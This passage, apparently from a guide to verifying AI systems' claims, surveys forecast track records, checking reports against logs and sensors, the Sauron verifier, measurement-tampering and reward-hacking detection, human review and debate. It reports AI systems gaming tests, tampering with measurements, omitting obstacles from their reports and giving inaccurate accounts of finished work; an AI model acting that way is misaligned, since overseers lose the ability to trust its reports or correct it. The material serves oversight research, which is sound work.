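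The operators can also ask for a new forecast each week, keeping the first one on record so that the system can't replace it. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed past events to 12 models, letting them search only news dated up to each forecast. The models' average Brier score, on a scale for questions with several possible answers, improved from 0.670 early in an event to 0.606 towards the end. Without search tools, the average stayed flat. Even with them, all 12 models did worse than prediction-market prices from the same dates. Replays produce a track record in days instead of months, but there is a risk that later information leaks to the models.

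A proxy can also be another forecast. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on the results of thousands of past comparisons between research methods. It picked the better of two ideas 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5. Such a model could help the operators decide which schedulers to try first, but it would need its own track record before they could rely on its prediction about P.

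The best evidence about a system's 80% forecast for a trial is its record of forecasts about similar trials, but short records are unreliable. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to its leaderboard because it needs about that many days of predictions to estimate performance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard. By April, three of them had dropped below the superforecasters as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

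"Similar" predictions must be defined narrowly. In Tu and colleagues' unpublished experiments, every model ranked a set of battery electrolytes almost perfectly by how well they conduct ions, scoring at least 0.89. No model scored above 0.07 when ranking the same electrolytes by the range of voltages they can withstand. A good record of predicting running times might therefore be weak evidence about forecasts of waiting times.

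With a relevant record, the operators can correct the forecast instead of just accepting or rejecting it. If the AI system has made 50 earlier forecasts of 80% about trials like this one, and 30 of the events happened, the operators should plan on something close to 60%. This could change their decision. Suppose that rolling out the scheduler before the trial would save £100,000 if P's event happens and cost £200,000 if it doesn't. The rollout then has an expected gain of £40,000 at 80% and an expected loss of £20,000 at 60%.

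## Checking reported facts against sensors and records

Last week's trial is over, so the operators can now check both parts of claim F, the 400 machines (F1) and the 12% fall in mean waiting time (F2). They need evidence that the AI system did not write and need to know how that evidence could be wrong.

### Finding and retrieving the evidence

People can observe some facts with an instrument. If the AI system reports that a server room is at 24 °C, someone can read the thermometer. This works only while the fact lasts. To check last week's waiting times, the operators depend on what a log recorded at the time. They know other facts, such as the highest temperature at which a supplier guarantees its machines, only from documents.

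In each case, someone locates the source, retrieves it without going through the AI system, compares it with the claim and records a verdict. If they can't retrieve the source, they record the verdict as "unresolved".

| Claim | Locator | Independent retrieval | Comparison | Unresolved if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The room is at 24 °C" | The sensor's number and the time | Read the sensor directly | Equal within the sensor's known error | The sensor is offline |
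| "Job 5113 waited 22 minutes" | Queue log, job 5113, submission and start times | Query the log from a read-only account | Exact | The entry is missing |
| "The supplier guarantees the machines up to 35 °C" | The manual's edition and page | Download the manual from the supplier | A person or model reads the passage | Nobody can obtain that edition |

A locator should be precise enough for a stranger to find the evidence. "See the logs" is too vague. Reviewers should retrieve the evidence themselves, because an AI system that pastes a log entry into its report could have altered or invented it.

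Checking claims against documents takes extra care because the same page can be cited for two different claims. A supplier's manual is enough to confirm what the supplier guarantees, but it could be wrong about the temperature at which the machines actually fail.

### Sauron: evidence before verdicts

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that applies these steps when judging an AI agent's work against a list of criteria. Sauron can inspect the final state of the agent's environment, such as saved files, and the trace, a record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

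In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the user's account data. Sauron checks this as follows:

1. An investigator, which is a language model, searches both records. It finds a total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved.
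2. It submits each finding as a claim, with a type of evidence and a locator.
3. A separate verifier fetches the content at that locator. Software compares exact values. If the claim needs interpretation, another model call sees only the claim and the cited content, so the investigator's reasoning can't sway it.
4. If the verifier can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and tells the investigator why.
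5. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and it keeps a list of those claims as a receipt. Here the totals differ, so the criterion is "unmet".

Sauron has no "unresolved" verdict, so if the evidence doesn't settle a criterion, it marks the criterion "unmet" and flags the missing evidence. This leaves an agent no reason to hide evidence. But operators who want to know what happened should treat flagged criteria as unresolved, since a missing log entry doesn't show that a trial never took place.

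The researchers tested Sauron on 100 recorded tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. People had judged the agent's work on 2,586 criteria and found about 30% of them unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its main model, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts were correct. Gandalf, the best of the other systems, inspects the final state but not the trace. It found 94% of the unmet criteria, and 90% of its "unmet" verdicts were correct. Sauron also cost 23% less to run than Gandalf. Autorubric, which reads only the agent's response, had an F1 score (a combination of the two rates) of 0.65, compared with 0.96 for Sauron.

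The researchers also planted faults in recordings of other tasks and paired each faulty recording with a clean one. There were 637 pairs.

| Verifier | Faulty recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full trace | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, standard version | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric, standard version | 51% | 68% |

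Both rivals did much better with access to the trace, but they still missed many conflicts between the agent's account and the final state. Even with the full trace, they flagged clean recordings more often than recordings with this fault. Sauron caught most of these faults by comparing the two records.

On a smaller set of 860 criteria, removing Sauron's access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing its check on individual claims lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Using a language model instead of software for exact comparisons made almost no difference to accuracy, but the test contained few such comparisons, and software has the advantage of giving repeatable answers.

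Sauron disagreed with the human judges on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than about the evidence. The operators could face the same problem with F, because a trial could be said to "cover" a machine that never ran a job.

Tests with planted faults probably overstate how well Sauron would work in everyday use. On 148 recordings of real agent errors, it found on average 73% of the error locations in general assistant tasks and 43% in software tasks. It got both the location and the type of error right only 44% and 10% of the time, respectively, although it still beat both rivals. Sanayei and colleagues also warn that text written by the agent can mislead the models doing the checking, and they have not tested Sauron against an agent trained to fool it. Sauron can check a claim only against what the records contain,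 so it would pass a false claim that matched a faulty log.

### How much a second sensor adds

One way to guard against a faulty instrument is to add another, but this helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Suppose that two sensors detect whether a machine is running, and that each gives a false "yes" about 5% of the time when the machine is off. Part of this comes from a shared fault. Both sensors report through the same controller, and 2% of the time the controller sticks on "yes". The rest of the time, each sensor has its own 3% chance of a false "yes", independent of the other. Each sensor is therefore wrong with probability

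0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494.

If all their errors were independent, both sensors would be wrong together with probability 0.0494², or 0.24%. With the shared fault, the probability is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03² = 0.0209,

or 2.1%, which is more than eight times as high. A third sensor on the same controller changes the last term to 0.03³ and brings the total down only to 2.0%.

| Number of sensors | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, with the shared fault |
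|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 2 | 0.24% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.012% | 2.0% |

However many sensors the operators attach to this controller, the chance that all of them are wrong will never fall below 2%. Agreement can't reveal this problem, because the sensors also agree when the common cause makes them all wrong. The Lean checkers that shared a bug because they shared a design had the same problem. If the third sensor instead bypasses the controller, all three will be wrong only 0.0209 × 0.0494, or 0.10%, of the time, even if that sensor is just as unreliable as the others.

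According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), another observer helps only if it separates two cases that none of the existing observers can tell apart. In this example, the two cases are a machine that is running and a machine that is off while the controller is stuck. Every sensor on the controller gives the same reading in both cases, but a meter on the machine's power cable gives different readings. Before buying another sensor, the operators should be able to name two cases that it would tell apart.

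Overseers can test the instruments they already have. Nuclear inspectors, for example, need to know that nobody has tampered with their radiation detectors to hide a treaty violation. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a challenge-and-response test that covers several components of a measuring system at once. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) extends the method to several detectors, where the normal pattern is non-linear and a simple threshold may not be enough to detect tampering.

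The data centre could run a much simpler test of this kind. An operator submits 50 dummy jobs, holds each one in the queue for a known time and then checks the wait recorded in the log. If the log shows a nine-minute wait for a job held for ten minutes, something is wrong with the clocks or the logging software.

### When the AI system can change the measurements

An AI system can also be the common cause of false readings, since one with enough access could alter every sensor at once. If developers reward a system for good measurements, it may learn to produce them without doing the work, which is called measurement tampering. For example, it might change a program's tests so that they always pass.

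*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying measurement tampering. In the simplest dataset, short Python programs describe a vault that holds a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" act on the vault, and three measurements then test whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed list of the contents. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements, so all three wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

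The programs are split into a trusted set, where they are simple and the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they are more complex and the measurements are sometimes wrong. The detector never receives labels showing which measurements in the untrusted set are wrong. This resembles a case where developers understand a system's early behaviour but can't follow what it does after further training.

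Some untrusted programs are real positives, where all three measurements indicate a diamond and the diamond is there. Others are fake positives, where all three measurements indicate a diamond but it is gone. A detector gives each program a score, and its AUROC is the chance that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake positive. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

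The method that did best on most of the datasets uses failed tampering. If the robber fools only two of the three measurements, the third contradicts them. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to distinguish these contradictory cases from trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that fooled all three measurements.

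*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on stories in which an AI system may try to deceive an auditor. But on the most realistic dataset, in which a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, no method did much better than the simplest ones.

When Daniels and colleagues ran the probe again, it scored 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect small differences in training explain the change, and warn against comparing their results directly with the earlier ones. They also tested a new method, ACE, which trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted cases but disagree confidently on some of the new ones. Ideally, one classifier learns to follow the diamond and the other the measurements. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault programs without using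 any measurements from the untrusted set, so it could be useful against a system that never leaves contradictory readings.

Researchers now also use language models with no special training to look for tampering in transcripts of an AI system's work. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public datasets on reward hacking, in which a system satisfies a test without doing the intended task. They gave 5,021 examples to six such models. Of the models with complete results, the best two had an overall accuracy of about 93% and wrongly flagged 2–4% of the clean examples.

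Four of the models judged at least 98% of cases correctly when the possible hack was a change to the code that calculates the reward. The same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate overall on long recordings of agents using tools than on other examples, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. These recordings differed from the other examples in several ways, so their length may not be the reason for the drop.

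These results can't be compared directly with those from 2023, which cover only cases where every measurement looks good. They show that current models easily recognise blatant tampering in a short transcript. The operators' case is harder because a week-long trial produces a long record. Roger and colleagues also never tested their detectors against a system trained to evade them. A more dependable precaution is for the operators to prevent the AI system from writing to the meters and logs they will use to judge it.

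Training can't replace that precaution. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can't guarantee honest reports, even if the feedback is always correct. One system might report what it believes, while another reports whatever the evaluator will mark as correct. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the two can give the same answers and earn the same rewards.

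The difference appears when an instrument fails. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI weather reporter that learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If developers grade its answers against another weather station, a capable system will report its best estimate instead of the faulty reading. If they grade its answers against the jammed gauge, it scores higher by repeating "no wind". The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't estimate how often trained systems will be dishonest.

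### What AI systems leave out of their own reports

A sensor can refute a false statement in a report, but it can't show operators what the report left out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

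A report can omit a missing file and still contain only true claims. If the operators extract the claims and check each one, the report will pass because it contains no claim about the file.

The operators can deal with this by asking the same questions after every trial, namely which machines the trial excluded, whether the scheduler stopped at any point, and which files were unavailable. If the AI system answers "none" or "no", the operators can check that claim against the records. As with forecasts, the operators should choose the questions themselves.

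Confirming an answer of "none" requires checking the complete record. Sauron accepts a claim that an agent never used a particular tool only after checking every tool call in the trace. A search that returns no matches isn't enough, because the search term may be wrong or the results incomplete.

The AI system's actions also need checking against their effects. Some faults planted in the Sauron tests were silent failures, in which the agent tried to save a change but nothing changed. Sauron flagged every recording with a silent failure and none of the clean ones. Gandalf and Autorubric, even with the full trace, flagged the clean recordings more often. Similarly, the ScientistOne audit had to rerun the code to determine which reported scores were reproducible.

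### Facts known only from documents

Suppose the AI system adds that published studies show a coolant is safe for the data centre's circuit boards. The operators can't test this quickly with their own instruments, so they have to rely on the literature.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* tested how well AI systems verify scientific claims. The researchers took 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in biology, nuclear physics and astronomy, and used the experts' records to label each claim as supported or refuted.

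On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the label 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that experts had chosen as a reference, and 52.2% of the time when it read five abstracts from an automatic search. With either input, it answered "refute" too often because it treated a lack of clear support as evidence against the claim, when it should have answered "uncertain", which the test allowed.

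The researchers' own system, ProClaim, searches repeatedly. It records each fact it finds, the fact's source and whether the fact supports the claim, and uses this record to choose its next search. On the two databases that supplied the 406 claims, ProClaim matched 80% and 78% of the labels, compared with 66% and 48% for the model with five abstracts. Two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, did slightly better than ProClaim on the first database and slightly worse on the second.

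The benefit of an "uncertain" answer is clearest in the 85 nuclear physics claims. This set was harder because the researchers had removed claims that a model could answer from memory.

| Method | Correct | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with five abstracts | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Claude Code | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| ProClaim | 52% | 36% | 12% |

Claude Code and ProClaim made about the same number of mistakes, but ProClaim settled many more claims. The model given five abstracts was wrong more often than the other two combined. Confident wrong answers are dangerous for an operator, while Claude Code's many "uncertain" answers are only a nuisance.

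Some of the refuted claims were once published findings, including reports of planets that turned out not to exist. A search for such a planet could return the original paper and several reviews that repeat it, all of which share any fault in the original measurement. If that measurement has a 5% chance of being wrong and ten reviews copy it, there is a 5% chance that all eleven documents are wrong.

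A checker should trace each citation back to an observation and count the separate observations. Even separate experiments can share an error if they use the same faulty instrument or method. In one biology database, a claim counted as supported when at least five papers agreed, which is strong evidence only if the papers' errors are independent. The checker should also look for later corrections and retractions. If experts still disagree after reading the same evidence, the claim needs human review.

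### Checking F at the data centre

The operators have three sources for F: the AI system's summary, the data centre's own logs and a set of power meters. The meters have their own clocks, and the AI system can't write to them. Suppose that the sources give these results:

| Source | F1: machines in the trial | F2: change in mean waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's summary | 400 | 12% lower |
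| Data centre's logs | 400 on the trial list | 25.0 minutes before, 22.0 during the trial |
| Power meters | 388 drew power, 12 drew none | Start times agree with the log |

The summary and the trial list agree on F1, but this is weak evidence. The AI system took its figure from the list, which predates the trial, so both would show the same figure even if the machine had stayed switched off all week.

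The power meters show that 12 of the machines drew no power. Broken meters would also read zero, so the operators check the network equipment, which recorded no traffic from those 12 machines either. They reject F1, the claim that the trial ran on 400 machines, because it ran on at most 388. The AI system could resubmit the claim as "the trial list contained 400 machines", which is true but less useful.

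To check F2, the operators download the complete queue logs for both weeks and calculate the means themselves. The mean fell from 25.0 to 22.0 minutes, a drop of 12%, so the summary matches the logs.

The log could still be wrong. Suppose the queue server records when each job arrives, and the machine that runs the job records when it starts. If the queue server's clock had been three minutes fast during the trial, the log would show every job arriving three minutes later than it did. A 25-minute wait would be logged as 22 minutes, so waiting would appear to fall by 12% even if the new scheduler had made no difference. The AI system's summary would repeat the error because it uses the same log.

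To rule this out, the operators choose 200 jobs at random from each week. The users' computers recorded when they sent each job, and the power meters show when the machine's load jumped as the job started. The operators use these times to calculate each wait and compare it with the log's figure for the same job. This works better than comparing the sample's average wait with the whole week's, because waits vary so much that an average of 200 jobs could easily be a few minutes off by chance. A clock error of three minutes would show up in every job-by-job comparison.

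Suppose the two figures differ by less than three seconds on average in both weeks. With an error that small, the true fall must be between 11.6% and 12.4%, so the operators accept F2. They have confirmed that waiting time fell, but the original report said that the trial "cut" it. To show that the scheduler caused the fall, they would also have to rule out other explanations, such as shorter jobs in the second week.

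The operators then ask their standard questions, and the service log shows that the new scheduler crashed on Wednesday. The old program ran the queue for the next 20 hours. F2 is still true because it describes the whole week's average, but the summary didn't mention the crash. For anyone who needs the nightly jobs done on time, the crash probably matters more than the 12%.

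## Using human reviewers for what the other checks leave open

Proofs, outcomes and logs leave some of the operators' questions open. Four kinds of question go to people:

- **Value or importance.** The AI system called its scheduler elegant, and it might add that the scheduler shares the machines fairly between departments. The queue log shows how long each department waited, but someone has to decide what counts as fair.
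- **Unresolved verdicts.** The operators confirmed that mean waiting time fell by 12%, but they don't know whether the scheduler caused the fall. Someone has to weigh the remaining evidence or order another trial.
- **Disputed resolutions.** The operators agreed to annul forecast P if next month's trial ran for fewer than 20 days. Suppose it runs for 20 days, but the scheduler is down for most of one of them. The rule doesn't cover this, so someone has to decide whether that day counts.
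- **Claims with no mechanical check.** Examples are whether a Lean theorem means the same as the original claim, and whether a report is misleading even though every sentence in it is true.

Human reviewers can give a verdict on any claim the other checks leave open, even one they know nothing about, and on a review form a guess looks the same as a careful judgement. Operators therefore need a procedure that makes guessing harder and a way to measure how often reviewers are wrong.

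### A review procedure

The operators could handle the dispute about the 20 days as follows:

1. **Write the question.** Someone other than the AI system writes down what the reviewer has to decide: "Under the rule as written, did the trial run for at least 20 days?"
2. **Show the evidence first.** The reviewer sees the rule and the service log, with the relevant entries marked and the complete log available. They don't see the waiting-time result, because knowing whether the forecast came true could sway their reading of the rule. They also don't see the AI system's argument or anyone else's verdict.
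3. **Record a first verdict.** The reviewer enters "accepted", "rejected" or "unresolved", says how confident they are, and lists the log entries they relied on.
4. **Show one objection.** A second AI system, which had no part in the report, gives its best objection to the claim and points to something the reviewer can look up. The reviewer looks it up, then keeps or changes the verdict. Both verdicts stay on record.
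5. **Repeat with another reviewer.** A second person goes through the same steps without talking to the first. If they disagree, a more senior person decides, and the record shows the split.

The operators should also mix in some claims they know to be false. The share of these that reviewers accept is an estimate of the reviewers' false acceptance rate.

### Documents, passages and explanations

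Keeping the AI system's argument from the reviewer at first gives up the time an explanation would save. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the drawbacks of saving time this way. They had 162 American adults, recruited online, each judge 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong.

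One group of 54 people could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked closest to the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Verdicts correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 91% |
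| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 98% |

The last two columns follow from the two before them, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The times cover correct verdicts only.

People with explanations were the fastest, but they missed more than half of the wrong answers. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, because these people made up for their misses by accepting nearly all the right answers, which were more common. Explanations are therefore a poor choice for an operator who mainly wants to stop false claims.

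The three groups were equally confident in their verdicts. People in the explanation group didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI system that had written the answers more than the other groups did.

The explanations in this experiment were one-sided because the researchers told the model to justify the answer, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The model sometimes pointed out the error anyway. A model told to look for errors might have done less harm. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result, and Irons and colleagues expect professionals might accept fewer explanations.

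The kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy for short answers, such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations. Three paragraphs can leave out something that a summary depends on, so the procedure above marks the relevant entries but keeps the complete log available.

Explanations that keep to the evidence may be safer. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), the AI system explained its verdicts by picking out relevant parts of the evidence and stating how each part affected the verdict. People who saw these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. The researchers warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive.

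Another idea is to show people the model's two best answers and let them choose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 low-confidence questions, where a pipeline would most need human judgement. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions that the AI model had answered correctly, where it least needed help. On the 76 that it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

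Reviewers may also like a tool that doesn't improve their judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers built an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. The operators should test a tool like this on claims they already know to be true or false before adopting it, because reviewers could be wrong about whether it helps.

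### What reviewers believe about the error rate

Reviewers also decide how hard to look based on how often they expect to find something. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages*, but the reviewer was always the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, not a person.

The model checked short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained one wrong figure. The model could look up any of the nine figures in the companies' official filings. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost.

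When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figures remained in the briefs. When he told it that only 3% of drafts were faulty, it didn't look anything up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 9 of the briefs still contained a wrong figure.

The model reasoned correctly from the times given in its instructions, but it assumed that 3% of drafts were faulty when the true rate was 30%. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes. At a 3% fault rate, skipping the check loses 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes on average, so skipping looks like the better choice. At 30%, the average loss is 180 minutes.

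A warning didn't fix this. In another 40 reviews, Lijo gave the model the 3% figure and told it to treat claims about track records as unverified. In 26 of them, the model described the figure as unverified and then looked nothing up. But whenever it looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the error.

Lijo says the experiment is not direct evidence about people, but he points to a similar pattern in an earlier study of management consultants. Researchers gave them a task chosen to be just beyond what GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short guide to using it averaged 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time, while those without GPT-4 averaged 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Trusting the model too much could explain this, but so could having little to lose from a wrong answer.

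The operators should therefore never pass on an AI system's own account of its reliability to the people or models reviewing it. They can give reviewers a measured error rate, but establishing a low rate takes many checks. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, if *n* randomly chosen claims all pass a careful check, the operators can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a figure of 3%, they would need to check about 100 claims and find no errors.

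### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They argued that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone might still recognise it once the other side points it out.

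*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

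Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, compared with 50% for random guessing. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, more than two in five participants were still wrong.

A single AI adviser gave no such gain. In that experiment, one model argued for one of the two statements, and the participant could ask it questions. The statement it argued for was false half the time. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while people became more confident. This arrangement is common, since it is what happens when someone asks a chatbot to defend its own answer.

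Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk. When individual verdicts were pooled by a confidence-weighted vote, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it with one another. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Operators can save time by collecting verdicts separately instead of holding a meeting.

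Confidence was informative here, since 75% of people who said they were at least 85% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same sample. This is compatible with the result about the interface that raised confidence without raising accuracy. Confidence can help show which of two reviewers using the same tool is more likely to be right but be useless for comparing two tools.

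Debate helped AI judges much less. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the change was not statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues also told models to start from a true or a false belief, to imitate the human participants. With those instructions, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, while the other three commercial models barely changed. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three.

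In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates the successes from the failures. A strong model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic running on the same model accepted or disputed the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this judge with one that was given only the solver's defence of its own work.

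The critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge worked through its objection independently. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic had said. For example, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct judgments without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. People make a similar mistake when they accept an AI explanation without checking it.

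Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment, the critic's first message gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. That is why the procedure above gives the reviewer one objection instead of a full debate.

### Why results for one question may not hold for another

Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge information they lack. Elasky and colleagues report that in earlier reading comprehension experiments, debate often helped when debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see, but helped less when the judge could read it too. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results. The AI judges had probably met the relevant facts in training, so they started at around 85% and had much less to learn than the people did.

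This suggests that debate would help with some of the operators' open questions but not others. A reviewer deciding whether the scheduler caused the fall in waiting time may not have considered that jobs were shorter in the second week. A critic could point this out, and the reviewer could confirm it in the log. In the dispute about the 20 days, the reviewer already has the rule and the log, so a critic has less to add.

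Whether the scheduler shares machines fairly is even further from what these experiments tested. Every question in them had a known right answer, so the researchers could tell that debate had helped. Fairness is a question of value, and a debate about it could change many minds without anyone being able to say whether the change was an improvement.

Even among factual questions, the experiments cover a narrow range. Carro and colleagues note that their questions were hard because the topics were obscure, and that answering them didn't require long chains of reasoning. No outside expert had checked their statements. Elasky and colleagues used tasks whose solutions a computer could test, and they leave open whether a critic would help with tasks like designing an experiment.

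In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models that disagreed about an expert-level question try to find the exact point on which they differed. Either model could change its answer. A weaker model then gave the final verdict, which was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The researchers included only questions that at least one of the two models had answered correctly at the start, and they assumed that both models were reasoning honestly. An operator who suspects that an AI system is hiding something can't assume honesty, and two models with the same blind spot could agree on a wrong answer.

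### How much repeated checks help

A reviewer who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to test parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how quickly such tests reduce false acceptance when the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the AI system multiplies two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and reports the answer as *C*. Repeating the multiplication by hand would take hours. In a shortcut called Freivalds' check, the reviewer picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. The two always match if *C* is right, and match at most half the time if it is wrong.

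Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the reviewer carries out correctly, here 0.5. Let *c* be the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly, say 0.99. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the reviewer gets wrong. Its chance of passing one check is then at most

*cq* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*) = 0.505.

If the reviewer accepts the claim only after *n* passes in a row, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 0.505<sup>*n*</sup>. A true claim fails if the reviewer mistakenly rejects it in any of the *n* checks, so more checks also mean more false rejections.

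| Checks in a row | False claim accepted, at most | True claim rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

Zhang and colleagues can multiply these chances together without assuming that the checks are independent. It is enough that a false claim's chance of passing the next check is at most 50.5%, whatever happened in the earlier checks and however the AI system adapts its answers. Choosing a new random column each time ensures that *q* still holds for each check, but the reviewer must also remain at least 99% reliable, even when tired.

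Five people reading the same explanation don't meet this condition. If a misleading sentence fools the first reader, it will probably fool the others too. This is a common-cause error, like the stuck controller that several sensors shared. Asking one person the same question five times has the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues compare five small checks, called Freivalds' checks, with one full calculation. In their example, a reviewer who multiplies the tables out in full accepts a false answer up to 6.2% of the time, because long calculations are prone to mistakes. The five small checks reduce this limit to 3.3%, but they may reject up to 8.9% of true answers, compared with 6.2% for the full calculation. The 8.9% is higher than the 4.9% in the table mainly because it allows for the AI system sometimes giving an inadequate reply.

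Zhang and colleagues assumed the human error rates in this comparison rather than measuring them. If the full calculation is half as demanding as they assumed, its false acceptance rate falls to 3.4% and the small checks lose almost all of their advantage. Their simulations used AI models in place of human reviewers, and answers that survived the questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

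Random checks are also poor at finding a single hidden fault. Suppose the claim is that 100 requirements all hold, but one fails. A reviewer who picks requirements at random, and may pick the same one twice, needs 299 checks to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. Checking all 100 once would be quicker. Random checks save work when a false claim would break many requirements, as a wrong product does in Freivalds' check.

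This arithmetic doesn't apply to questions of value. The chance that an unfair scheduler passes a fairness test is unknown, because people have to agree on what the test is.

### When experts disagree

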